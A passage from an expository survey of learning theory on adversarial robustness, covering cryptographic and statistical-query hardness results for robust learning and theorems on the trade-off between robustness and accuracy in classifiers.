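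Both earlier constructions show why relaxing the definition slightly can make such a difference. In the class on which proper learners fail, each flaw is a single point in its perturbation set. If the alterations are distributed continuously over the set, that point has probability zero, so it doesn't count under the relaxed definition.

In the Gaussian model, if each coordinate shifts by a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, the shifts mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by $\epsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt3$ instead of the worst-case $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. For the one-example classifier at $d = 10^8$, with the same noise and $\epsilon$ as before, the typical change is less than a thousandth of the margin, while the worst-case change is ten times the margin. An adversary can therefore make this classifier fail on almost every input, even though almost all shifts of this size are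 harmless.

Whether the relaxation is acceptable depends on the threat model. It suits sensor noise, bad weather or typing errors, which are not chosen to make the model fail. An attacker who can search will look for the small share of alterations on which the relaxed definition allows failure, just as Gilmer and colleagues used search to find errors on their spheres that random sampling had missed.

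## Theorems on the computation robust learning needs

The argument that computation is the obstacle to robustness rests on specially constructed tasks. Bubeck and colleagues built the first in 2018. Cryptographic versions soon followed, and one of these needs almost no mathematics.

### A plain label and an encrypted one

The task, from *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019), uses a pseudorandom function $F_k$, a standard cryptographic tool that turns a string of bits $x$ into a single bit using a secret key $k$. Anyone with the key can compute $F_k(x)$ quickly, but without it no efficient algorithm can predict the value at a new $x$ noticeably better than a coin toss, even after seeing the values at many other strings.

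Let the label $y$ be 0 or 1. Each example starts with a random string $x$ of, say, 100 bits. The encrypted label is $c = y \oplus F_k(x)$, which equals $y$ when $F_k(x)=0$ and the opposite of $y$ when $F_k(x)=1$. The learner receives the input

$$\big(y,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x, c)\big),$$

where Encode is an error-correcting code. Such a code spreads a message over a longer string, so that anyone can recover the message even after an adversary flips an eighth of the bits. The key is the same for the whole dataset, and the learner doesn't know it.

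Every input therefore contains the label twice. The first bit is the label itself, so an ordinary learner soon reaches zero error on unperturbed inputs. But an adversary can erase this copy by setting the first bit to 0 in every input, which takes at most one flip per input. The learner can still decode the rest of the string to recover $x$ and $c$, but it needs the key to compute $y$ from them, so its accuracy drops to 50%. Someone who has the key can ignore the first bit and classify every input correctly, even after the adversary flips an eighth of the string.

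A wrong key agrees with each example only about half the time, so 120 examples are almost certain to rule out all $2^{100}$ keys except the right one, and more data would not help. Finding the right key is hard because a computer that tested $10^{15}$ keys per second would need about 40 million years to try them all, and if $F_k$ is a good pseudorandom function, no other method is fast enough to be practical.

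Like most of cryptography, this argument assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) used a weaker assumption in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. They take any problem that is hard to learn in the ordinary sense, copy each input bit $2k+1$ times so that a majority vote undoes $k$ flips, and append the label as one extra bit. Learning the resulting problem robustly is at least as hard as learning the original. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) goes further and derives hardness of learning from NP-hardness, which is a weaker assumption than those of cryptography. Its result requires that the learner also use little data.

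### Statistical queries and gradient descent

All these results rest on assumptions that nobody has proved. Bubeck and colleagues avoided such assumptions by restricting the learner instead. In the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s, the learner never sees individual examples. It chooses a function $\psi$ with values between 0 and 1 and receives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(x,y)\big] + \xi, \qquad |\xi| \le \tau,$$

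the average of $\psi$ over the data distribution with an error of at most $\tau$. The learner can ask many such queries, each depending on earlier answers. About $T/\tau^2$ examples are enough to answer $T$ queries to precision $\tau$.

Gradient descent seems to fit this description well. At each step, it changes every weight in proportion to the derivative of the loss averaged over some examples, and each of these averages is a statistical query. Logistic regression and support vector machines fit too.

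Whether gradient descent on small batches of examples is limited to what statistical queries can do depends on the batch size $b$ and the rounding error $\rho$ in the gradient. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* that this limit holds when $b$ is much larger than $\log(n)/\rho^2$, where $n$ is the input dimension. They also proved that when $b$ is below $1/(8\rho)$, gradient descent can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples. If $\rho$ is 0.001, the first result applies to batches of well over a million examples and the second to batches smaller than 125. Many real training runs use batch sizes between these.

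However, the imitation requires a specially designed network whose gradients pick out single examples and whose weights carry out some other algorithm. An ordinary network trained from random weights is unlikely to do this. The statistical query model is therefore a reasonable approximation of normal training, but a lower bound in the model doesn't strictly apply to every run of gradient descent.

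### Two classes that look like the same noise

Bubeck and colleagues prove that for any constants $M$ and $\varepsilon$, there is a task in $d$ dimensions for which an efficient algorithm finds a simple linear classifier that solves the task on ordinary inputs. Another classifier for the same task withstands every shift of length $M$, and a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to identify it. But learning a classifier that withstands shifts of length $\varepsilon$, however small, takes a number of statistical queries exponential in a power of $d$, even when the query answers are more precise than any polynomial number of examples could make them.

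The construction starts with two distributions on a line. Class A takes the values $-1$ and $1$ with probability $1/2$ each. Class B takes the value $0$ with probability $2/3$ and the values $\pm\sqrt3$ with probability $1/6$ each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, as does a standard normal distribution. But no value of A is within 0.73 of a value of B, so the classes are easy to separate even after a small shift. With more points, the classes can match more moments of the normal distribution. Ten points for A and eleven for B match the first 19 moments, although the gap between the classes shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of matching moments. Bubeck and colleagues also blur the points slightly to make the distributions smooth.

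We now choose $k$ perpendicular directions at random in $d$-dimensional space. An input follows A or B along each of these directions, depending on its class, and is ordinary normal noise in every other direction. The gaps along the $k$ directions add up to a distance of about $\sqrt{k/m}$, so anyone who knows the directions has a robust classifier.

A learner who doesn't know the hidden directions sees what looks like a round cloud of noise for both classes. The average of any product of up to $m$ coordinates is exactly what pure noise would give. With $d = 1{,}000$ and 19 matching moments, the shortest informative products have 20 factors, and there are more than $10^{41}$ of them. The proof covers every possible query, not just products. There are exponentially many nearly perpendicular choices for the hidden directions, and any one query can detect only a tiny fraction of them.

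So far the task is hard to learn even without an adversary. The last step adds one coordinate that is 0 for one class and a small number $\rho$ for the other. A linear classifier can read the label from this coordinate, but an adversary who can shift inputs by slightly more than $\rho$ can erase the difference. Degwekar and colleagues borrowed this trick for their visible first bit.

Some algorithms don't work by statistical queries, such as nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the closest training example. Bubeck and colleagues believe that these algorithms also fail on their task, because an input's distances to the two classes have almost the same distribution, but they have no proof. In 2018 the only problems known to need exponentially many statistical queries but be quickly solvable by other methods involved linear equations over finite fields, which are very different from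 this task.

### When the robust classifier itself is too slow

Bubeck, Lee and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018) that a task may have a robust classifier that takes too much computation to run. The four explanations in the earlier 2018 paper assumed that a robust classifier, once found, would be usable. Suppose one class consists of random 200-bit strings and the other of outputs from a pseudorandom generator, which stretches 100 random bits into 200 that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from random ones. At most $2^{100}$ of the $2^{200}$ possible strings are outputs, so almost every random string is far from all of them. A robust classifier therefore exists in principle, but using it would mean checking up to $2^{100}$ outputs.

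They then chose a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its outputs easy to recognize. The secret is the pair of prime factors of a large number. With it, an efficient classifier exists but remains hard to learn. Degwekar and colleagues found that this classifier has to undo the adversary's flips by trying every combination, so it is efficient only against a small fixed number of flips. Five flips in 1,000 bits can be arranged in about 8 trillion ways. The error-correcting code in their own task removes this problem.

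Another version of the encrypted-label task has no usable robust classifier because it replaces $F_k$ with a table of random bits, one for each possible $x$. No short key can reproduce the table, so no model of feasible size can recover the label after the adversary erases the first bit. Degwekar and colleagues prove this without a cryptographic assumption.

If an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn, a better source of information, such as someone who has the key, could make a small model robust immediately. If no efficient robust classifier exists, neither more training nor longer reasoning at inference time will help. Photographs probably belong to the first case, since people recognize objects quickly and fairly robustly.

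Degwekar and colleagues give a further example, in which even a perfect generative model of the training distribution would not make a learner's classifier robust. One class consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and the other consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. From examples, a learner can work out the code and generate new examples of both classes. The adversary flips random bits. With codewords of 10,000 bits and the constants in the paper's sketch, about 10 flips are enough to make robust learning hard in the version with a trapdoor, although an efficient robust classifier exists. In the version without a trapdoor, no efficient robust classifier exists at about 1,000 flips. Both claims rest on standard or closely related assumptions about decoding noisy messages. The task is a counterexample to the idea that modelling ordinary data well enough must eventually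 bring robustness.

### How the adversary's budget changes the answer

Even a very simple class of rules can be learnable or unlearnable depending on how many bits the adversary may flip. Gourdeau and colleagues studied monotone conjunctions, rules that output "yes" exactly when every bit in some fixed set is 1. They define robust error slightly differently, taking the correct answer to be the true rule's output on the *altered* input, so altering the input may change the correct answer.

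Suppose the rule gives "yes" only when 40 particular bits are all 1, and the inputs are random strings. Only about one input in $10^{12}$ gives "yes", so a million training examples will almost certainly all be labeled "no", and a learner can't tell from them which bits matter. Always answering "no" then has almost zero error on unperturbed inputs. But more than half of all inputs have at least 20 of the 40 bits set to 1. An adversary who can flip 20 bits can set the rest to 1, which changes the right answer to "yes" and makes "no" wrong.

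In general, Gourdeau and colleagues prove that a learner can tolerate roughly on the order of $\log n$ flips, where $n$ is the number of input bits. Within this limit, the rule is either short enough to learn or so long that the adversary can rarely change the rule's answer. No learner can handle more flips using a polynomial number of random examples.

This barrier concerns data, since unlimited computation would not overcome it. A different kind of data would help. If the learner may choose inputs and ask for their labels, it can identify the rule exactly in $n$ questions by starting with a string of ones, setting each bit to 0 in turn and seeing when the label changes.

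Under the same definition, and with no restriction on the distribution, almost no class is robustly learnable even against a single bit flip. If two bits always agree in the training data, no learner can identify which one determines the label, and flipping either makes them disagree. This doesn't contradict Hanneke and Shaeiri's matching sample bounds, because those bounds keep the original label after the alteration and compare the learner with the best robust classifier in the class.

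Developers often don't know how much an adversary can alter an input, or even what kind of alteration to expect. Döttling, Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and Metrics*, show that robustness can require a larger model when developers lack this knowledge. In a simplified version of their task, an input contains three encryptions of its label under three very long keys, and the adversary can replace one of them. If developers know in advance which one, a model with room for a single key is enough. If the adversary chooses after training, a small model fails because the adversary replaces the one encryption it can decrypt. A model that stores all three keys succeeds by majority vote, so extra parameters do improve robustness in this task.

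### Would natural hard tasks give us cryptography?

Every task shown to be hard so far is artificial, and nobody has proved anything similar for natural images or text. Bubeck and colleagues call whether this can be done the most important open question for their thesis. The question is difficult even to state, since researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images is.

Degwekar and colleagues offer an indirect argument that natural tasks are easier. Suppose a task has a robust classifier that is right on at least 90% of inputs under attack, but one efficient adversary can alter the inputs so that every efficiently learned classifier is right on at most 60%. The robust classifier can tell the altered inputs of the two classes apart, so they must be very different, yet no efficient algorithm can distinguish them. Cryptographers know how to build one-way functions from any such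 pair of distributions. Under some further conditions, the pair also gives a weak form of public-key encryption, with the robust classifier used for decryption.

This leads to what they call a win-win, in which either an efficient method learns the robust classifier or the task provides new cryptography. They would find it very surprising if photographs of everyday objects contained a cryptosystem, and they tentatively conclude that for natural tasks with a robust classifier, researchers simply haven't found the right algorithm yet.

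The theorem, however, covers only an extreme kind of hardness. It requires a single adversary that defeats all learners, whereas real attackers usually tailor their alterations to one model. Degwekar and colleagues do not know how to get one-way functions from tasks that are hard only against tailored attacks. The theorem also requires learners to do little better than chance. A task on which efficient training reached 70% accuracy under attack but could never reach 95% would fit neither case of the win-win result. The situation with images is closer to this. "Efficient" here means polynomial time, which could still be far too slow for a large network.

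Existing defences are evidence against the most pessimistic reading. No efficient learner beats chance on the artificial tasks once the adversary acts, but adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reached over 60% accuracy under attack, where guessing among the ten classes gives 10%. Döttling and colleagues also point to randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to an input before classifying it. This gives a provable degree of robustness on tasks whose classifiers tolerate such noise, as those for many natural tasks do. Natural images therefore can't be hard in the way the encrypted label is, at least for small alterations, though a computational barrier might still explain why accuracy under attack remains well below accuracy on unaltered images.

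### The cost hidden in RERM

The sample bounds in favour of robust learning count each run of RERM as a single step, regardless of how much computation it takes. Even so, Montasser proved in 2026 that the number of runs can be very large. It depends on the dual VC dimension $v^*$, which is the size of the largest set of classifiers that is shattered in the dual sense. A set is shattered in this sense if, for every possible pattern of answers, some input makes the classifiers give that pattern.

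For every VC dimension $v$ and every number of training examples, Montasser constructs classes with $v^* = 2^{v+1}-1$ on which any learner that runs RERM fewer than $v^*$ times can have robust error above $1/5$ with probability at least $1/3$. For $v = 30$, $v^*$ is about two billion, while ordinary learning needs only one run of ordinary error minimization, or three for the best possible guarantee.

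The case $v=1$, where $v^*=3$, shows why. In this construction, at most one classifier in the class is wrong at any given point. Suppose RERM has returned only two classifiers, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Some input with the correct label $+$ fools $f_1$ alone, and some input with the correct label $-$ fools $f_2$ alone. On both inputs, $f_1$ answers $-$ and $f_2$ answers $+$, so no way of combining their answers can do better than guessing. A third classifier breaks the tie, because at most one of the three can be wrong. Larger classes work the same way but need many more classifiers, and Montasser arranges the perturbation sets so that the adversary can nearly always reach such a confusing input.

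The exponential number probably doesn't matter in practice. For halfspaces, $v^*$ is about the same as $v$, and for networks with threshold units it is at most polynomial in $v$. The theorem also covers only learners that use RERM as a black box, so a method that exploits the structure of the class could need fewer runs.

Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that attacking a network of ReLU units, the most common kind of artificial neuron, is NP-hard. Making such a network robust during training is harder still, even for one example. The developer has to find weights for which no alteration of the input works, so checking each candidate set of weights already involves the attacker's whole search for one that does. Such problems belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most researchers believe to be strictly harder than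 NP. They suggest that this difference explains why attackers have broken so many published defences.

That explanation needs some caution, because ordinary training is also NP-hard in the worst case. Abbe and colleagues cite a 1992 result that this is true even for a network with two hidden units and data that such a network labelled perfectly. Ordinary training still works very well. A worst-case theorem shows that no method succeeds on all instances, and the instances that arise in practice may be much easier. The same could be true of adversarial training.

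### Hardness on the defender's side

Computational limits apply to attackers too. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) constructs classifiers whose adversarial examples exist but are infeasible to find. Each input carries a digital signature, a short string that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier rejects an input whose signature doesn't match, so an attacker who changes the rest of the input must forge a new signature, which would take an exhaustive search. In the full construction, each input also carries the key for checking its signature, protected by an error-correcting code so that a small change to the input can't replace the key.

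Garg and colleagues have a second construction in which the classifier must always give an answer. Its error is almost zero against attackers with limited computation and about one half against attackers with unlimited computation. They also prove a converse. If limiting an attacker's computation meaningfully reduces its success, then some problems in NP must be hard on average, at least when examples of the task are easy to generate.

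Present-day image classifiers offer no such protection, since a few gradient steps usually fool an ordinary network. Signatures work for a camera that can sign its own pictures, but they are little use against a chatbot user who writes the harmful prompt. It remains open whether natural tasks allow a similar defence. Marro and Lombardi do find that the advantage shifts to the defender for one kind of inference-time check, which is NP-hard to run but even harder to defeat. This gives some theoretical support for devoting computation to each input, although worst-case hardness is again weak evidence about typical attacks.

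### What a barrier would do to a scaling curve

If robust learning needs polynomially more compute than ordinary learning, models become robust later, but if it needs exponentially more, they may never become robust through scaling. Suppose that reaching a standard error of $e$ takes compute proportional to $e^{-2}$ and reaching the same robust error takes compute proportional to $e^{-6}$. On a plot with logarithmic axes, both errors fall along straight lines, but the robust line is much shallower. A million times more compute reduces standard error a thousandfold and robust error tenfold. If robust learning instead needs a fixed multiple of the compute for ordinary learning, say a thousand times as much, the two lines are parallel, and robust error reaches any given level three tenfold increases in compute after standard error does.

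With the encrypted label, by contrast, robust error stays at 50% until the learner finds the key, then drops to zero, so the curve shows no progress during the search. A learner that can test $10^{24}$ keys has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding a 100-bit key, and ten times more compute lets it search for a key only about 3.3 bits longer with the same chance of success. There could also be intermediate cases. If the compute required to reach robust error $e$ were proportional to $2^{1/e}$, error would keep falling, but going from 2% to 1% would require increasing compute from $2^{50}$ to $2^{100}$ units.

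A single scaling curve can't show which kind of barrier is present. The theorems describe how the required resources grow with the dimension of the input, while most scaling experiments keep the inputs the same and vary the model or the amount of training. Repeating an experiment at several image resolutions would be a more direct test. A flat curve under ordinary training is also weak evidence for a computational barrier, because ordinary training doesn't optimize for robustness. Better evidence would be adversarial training whose robust error on the *training* set stopped falling as compute grew, even though a robust classifier was known to exist. The CIFAR-10 network that Schmidt and colleagues trained had almost no robust error on its training images, so optimization succeeded for that dataset and attack.

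## Theorems on the conflict between robustness and accuracy

Most of the theorems on data and computation concern tasks where some classifier is both accurate and robust but is hard to find. On other tasks, no classifier is both, and beyond a certain point a model can become more accurate on ordinary inputs only by becoming less robust. Scaling could therefore make robustness worse on these tasks.

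### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task of this kind. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim \mathcal N(\eta y,\,1).$$

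When $p = 0.95$, $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 3/\sqrt d = 0.03$, a classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time. The sign of a single weak feature is right only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all the weak features has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time.

Suppose an adversary can shift every feature by up to $\epsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$. This is far too little to change the sign of $x_1$, but it is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so that the weak features look exactly as they would if the label were the opposite. Their average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The adversary can reverse the signal here, whereas in the Gaussian clouds of Schmidt and colleagues it could remove at most a quarter of the signal in each coordinate, and enough data made averaging robust.

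Tsipras and colleagues prove that if $p\ge\tfrac12$ and $\epsilon\ge 2\eta$, any classifier with standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

In the proof, an input is *consistent* if $x_1$ and the weak features point to the same label, and *mixed* if they point to different labels. Without an attack, a share $p$ of inputs is consistent, and the weak features are right on the mixed inputs. Under the attack, the weak features always point to the wrong label, so a share $p$ of inputs is mixed, with $x_1$ right. The rest are consistent, with both $x_1$ and the weak features wrong.

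Let $A$ be the probability that the classifier contradicts both sources on a consistent input, and $B$ the probability that it sides with $x_1$ on a mixed one. Attacked inputs look just like ordinary ones, so $A$ and $B$ are the same in both situations. Counting the cases gives

$$\text{standard error} = pA+(1-p)B,\qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = (1-p)A+pB .$$

Multiplying the standard error by $p/(1-p)$ gives $\tfrac{p^2}{1-p}A + pB$. This is at least as large as the accuracy under attack, because $p^2\ge(1-p)^2$ when $p\ge\tfrac12$.

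For $p = 0.95$ the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19, so a classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, one with 99% at most 19%, and one with 99.9% at most 1.9%. Classifiers can nearly reach these limits. For example, one that uses $x_1$ on a random fifth of inputs and the weak features on the rest has a standard error of about $0.2\times5\% = 1\%$ and a robust accuracy of about $0.2\times95\% = 19\%$.

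More data does not change this, because the proof covers every classifier, including one written by hand with complete knowledge of the distribution. A second theorem in the same paper describes the result of training with unlimited data. For $\eta\ge 4/\sqrt d$ and $p\le0.975$, ordinary training of a linear classifier (a support vector machine) gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training on the same distribution gives a classifier that uses only $x_1$ and whose standard and robust accuracy are both $p$. So a fairly robust classifier exists and is easy to learn, but ordinary training does not find it even with unlimited data.

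Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern with a linear classifier for handwritten 5s and 7s. When they used standard training on only the pixels most correlated with the label, the classifier was more robust than an adversarially trained one. Adding less correlated pixels raised standard accuracy but lowered robustness.

### Splitting robust error in two

Like Uesato and colleagues, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into errors on the original input and errors that only an alteration causes:

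$$R_U(h) = \mathrm{er}(h) + \Pr\big[h(x)=y \text{ and some } z\in U(x) \text{ has } h(z)\ne y\big].$$

They call the last term the *boundary error*, because the adversary pushes a correctly classified input across the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. Lower standard error reduces robust error only if the newly correct inputs are also far enough from the boundary. An input that becomes correct but stays too close to the boundary moves from the standard error to the boundary error, which leaves the robust error unchanged.

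Their own example of a conflict uses points spread evenly between 0 and 1. They divide the interval into strips of width $\epsilon$ and label them alternately $-1$ and $+1$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ there are ten strips, and an adversary who can move a point by 0.1 can always reach a strip with the other label. The table compares this task with that of Tsipras and colleagues.

| Task and classifier | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
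|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and weak features: strong feature only | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Strong and weak features: average of the weak ones | 0.13% | 99.74% | 99.87% |
| Strips: true label everywhere | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Strips: always $+1$ | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Zhang and colleagues turned the decomposition into a training method called TRADES. It minimizes the ordinary loss plus a penalty for the largest change in the prediction that an allowed alteration can cause. The developer chooses the penalty's weight. On the strips, a very small weight leads to the true labels and a very large one leads to the constant answer.

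### When the right answer changes

The strips are an odd example of failure because the classifier with 100% robust error gives the true label at every point. It is counted as wrong because the adversary moves a point to where the true label is different, while robust error still compares the prediction with the original label. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that much of the apparent conflict comes from this definition. They replace it with a *self-consistent* robust error, which compares the prediction at an altered input $z$ with the true label probabilities at $z$ instead of those at $x$. A model that reproduces the true probabilities everywhere then has no error of either kind, so robustness and accuracy no longer conflict.

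Pang and colleagues also show that the usual robust error, $R$, can be made too small. Let $C$ be the average over inputs of the largest change in the true label probabilities within the perturbation set. If $R$ and the self-consistent error are both measured with a proper distance, the self-consistent error is at least $|R-C|$. Reducing $R$ well below $C$ must therefore increase the self-consistent error, because the model becomes smoother than the true label probabilities. In a one-dimensional example with $C\approx0.12$, the self-consistent error began to rise when $R$ reached about that value, while $R$ continued to fall. They suggest this as one explanation of robust overfitting.

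The new definition seems right for the strips. It is less convincing for the conflict between strong and weak features, which it would also remove. After the attack, a typical input has $x_1$ favoring the original label with odds of 19 to 1 and the weak features favoring the other label with odds of about 66 million to 1. The other label is almost always correct for *ordinary* inputs that look like this, so a classifier that gives it has no self-consistent error.

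Suppose, though, that the strong feature is a suspicious link in an email and the weak features are its ordinary words. A spammer can add so many harmless words that an untampered message with the same features would probably be legitimate. By the self-consistent definition, a filter should let the spammer's message through, even though it is still spam. Against a real adversary, the usual definition of robust error is right when the alteration changes the evidence about an input's true class but not the class itself.

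### Why small error sets are close to almost everything

Other theorems derive a conflict from high-dimensional geometry. The cap argument for Gilmer and colleagues' spheres uses an *isoperimetric inequality*. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains this inequality with shapes in the plane. Of all shapes with a given area, a disc gains the least area when we add a border of fixed width. On a sphere, caps have this property.

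The inequality bounds the distance to the nearest error for nearly all points, and not just on average. Take a sphere of radius 1 in 1,001 dimensions and a model that errs on 1% of it. In the best case, the errors form a cap that starts 0.074 above the equator, so the points within 0.074 of an error make up at least half the sphere. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* supplies the next step. If a set covers at least half of a sphere in $n$ dimensions, the share of points farther than $\epsilon$ from it is at most

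$$\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}.$$

For $\epsilon = 0.1$ this is 0.42%. At least 99.5% of all points are therefore within 0.174 of an error, while two random points are typically 1.4 apart. If the model is wrong on only one point in a million, the distance increases to 0.25.

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) showed that the same two steps work in any space with *concentration of measure*, meaning that every set with half the probability is close to almost everything else. Examples include the sphere and inputs with many independent parts. If an input has $n$ such parts, an adversary needs to change only on the order of $\sqrt n$ of them. For 10,000 parts and a model with 1% errors, McDiarmid's inequality shows that an adversary can turn 99% of inputs into errors by changing about 300 parts of each. *Computational Concentration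 of Measure* (2019) gives attacks that find these changes in polynomial time when the error rate isn't negligible.

These results limit only imperfect classifiers. Mahloujifar and colleagues, like Gourdeau and colleagues, judge a prediction by the true label of the *altered* input, so a perfect classifier has no errors for an adversary to find. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* instead proves a theorem about the regions a classifier assigns to each class, which applies even if every prediction is right. Suppose ten classes are each spread evenly over a tenth of the same sphere. If the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to a class, at least 95.8% of that class's points are misclassified or within 0.1 of the classifier's boundary. But if the classes fill the sphere and the classifier is perfect, crossing that boundary also changes the true label, as it does on the strips.

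The guarantee also weakens when classes are compact. In this example it becomes vacuous once a class is about 237 times denser than a uniform spread over the sphere. Real images could easily be that concentrated, since neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. The paper illustrates this with "big MNIST", which replaces each pixel of a handwritten digit with a $b\times b$ block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions by $b^2$, but the length of every image and the perturbation needed to fool all classifiers both grow by a factor of $b$, so the task is no harder in relative terms.

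In experiments, the number of dimensions mattered less than how varied the images were. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions and digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136, yet the CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The paper's theorem for images with pixel values between 0 and 1 is also almost uninformative about the usual attacks that limit the change to each pixel, but it is much stronger for attacks that limit the total length of the change.

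Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, tried to bring the argument closer to real images. They assume that a smooth generator produces each image from $d$ random numbers, each with a standard normal distribution. Let $L$ be the generator's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If no class contains more than half the images, then for any classifier, the share of images whose predicted label a change of length $t$ can alter is at least

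$$1-\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-t^2/(2L^2)} .$$

For $t = 2L$ this is 83%. If $L = 1$ and $d = 10{,}000$, a typical image has length about 100, so a change 2% of that length is enough. The generator can also produce the altered image.

This theorem applies to people as well as networks. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision is robust to small changes, no smooth generator with many random inputs can describe natural images. Small pixel changes rarely seem to fool people, so such a generator probably does not describe real images, which considerably weakens the argument from geometry. Mahloujifar and colleagues likewise leave open whether images are concentrated. The geometry may still describe models before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that convolutional ReLU networks with random weights have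 adversarial examples at any constant depth and any width.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

Robustness and accuracy conflict only if the adversary can make inputs from different classes look alike. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is possible in four image collections. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, while attacks usually change each pixel by at most 0.031. In SVHN, a collection of house-number images, the distance is 0.094 after removing three duplicate or very noisy images out of 73,257, and the usual attack size is the same. MNIST and a subset of ImageNet have even larger gaps relative to the usual attacks, apart from a few bad images in the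 ImageNet subset.

If any two possible images from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than $r$. Such a change leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from all others, so the label stays the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict isn't inherent in these tasks and blame it on current training methods. They point out that the task of Tsipras and colleagues lacks this separation because its normal distributions overlap.

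But the measurements cover only the images in the datasets, as they acknowledge, and this is a serious limitation in high dimensions. Suppose we draw 50,000 inputs from the task with 10,000 weak features and apply the same test. Even the closest pair from opposite classes would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature, while the adversary can shift each feature by only 0.06. The sample would pass easily, although no classifier for that task can be both highly accurate and robust. The random noise in 10,000 features keeps inputs far apart but doesn't protect the small average signal that distinguishes the classes. A large distance between images therefore shows that some classifier is robust on those images, but gives little information about new ones.

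Their training experiments are better evidence that existing methods leave room for improvement. They added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to TRADES on SVHN. This raised accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4% and standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1%, so the network without dropout had not reached a point where raising one must lower the other.

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) points to people as classifiers that are both robust and accurate, as Bubeck and colleagues do. People count as robust because researchers usually choose perturbations too small for people to notice. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. In their task, people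 may correspond to the classifier that uses only the strong feature. Human vision is therefore good evidence that high robustness is compatible with high accuracy, but weaker evidence that it is compatible with the accuracy of the best models.

### Conflicts that come from limited data

Adversarial training can also reduce standard accuracy when the true rule is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In an example from Raghunathan and colleagues, each input has three coordinates, and the correct output is always the first. The learner chooses the linear function with the smallest weights among those that match its training examples.

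Suppose a linear model learns the smallest weights that fit its training examples, and the true weights are $(1,0,0)$. If its only example is the input $(0,0,1)$ with output 0, it sets all three weights to 0. Adding the input $(1,1,0)$ with its correct output 1 changes the weights to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which should be 0, is further away. If the coordinates have mean 0 and are uncorrelated, with variance 1 for the first and 10 for the second, the average squared error rises from 1 to $\tfrac14\cdot1+\tfrac14\cdot10 = 2.75$. A third example, $(0,1,0)$ with output 0, would fix the weights at exactly $(1,0,0)$ and remove the error.

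Adversarial training adds correctly labelled examples in much the same way, and these can make a model less accurate when it has too few others. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) describes a version where the true function is a staircase. Given a few points, ordinary training fits a straight line that is close to the staircase everywhere. Robust training has to fit the flat steps around those points, and it is less accurate elsewhere until it has points along the whole staircase.

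Unlabelled data can help here too. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear regression without noise, given unlimited unlabelled inputs, a robust form of self-training has standard error no higher than that of ordinary training, and robust error no higher than its own standard error. On CIFAR-10, they combined the 500,000 unlabelled images of Carmon and colleagues with the training method of Mądry and colleagues, which raised accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% on clean images and from 45.8% to 58.5% under attack. Ordinary training still did better on clean images.

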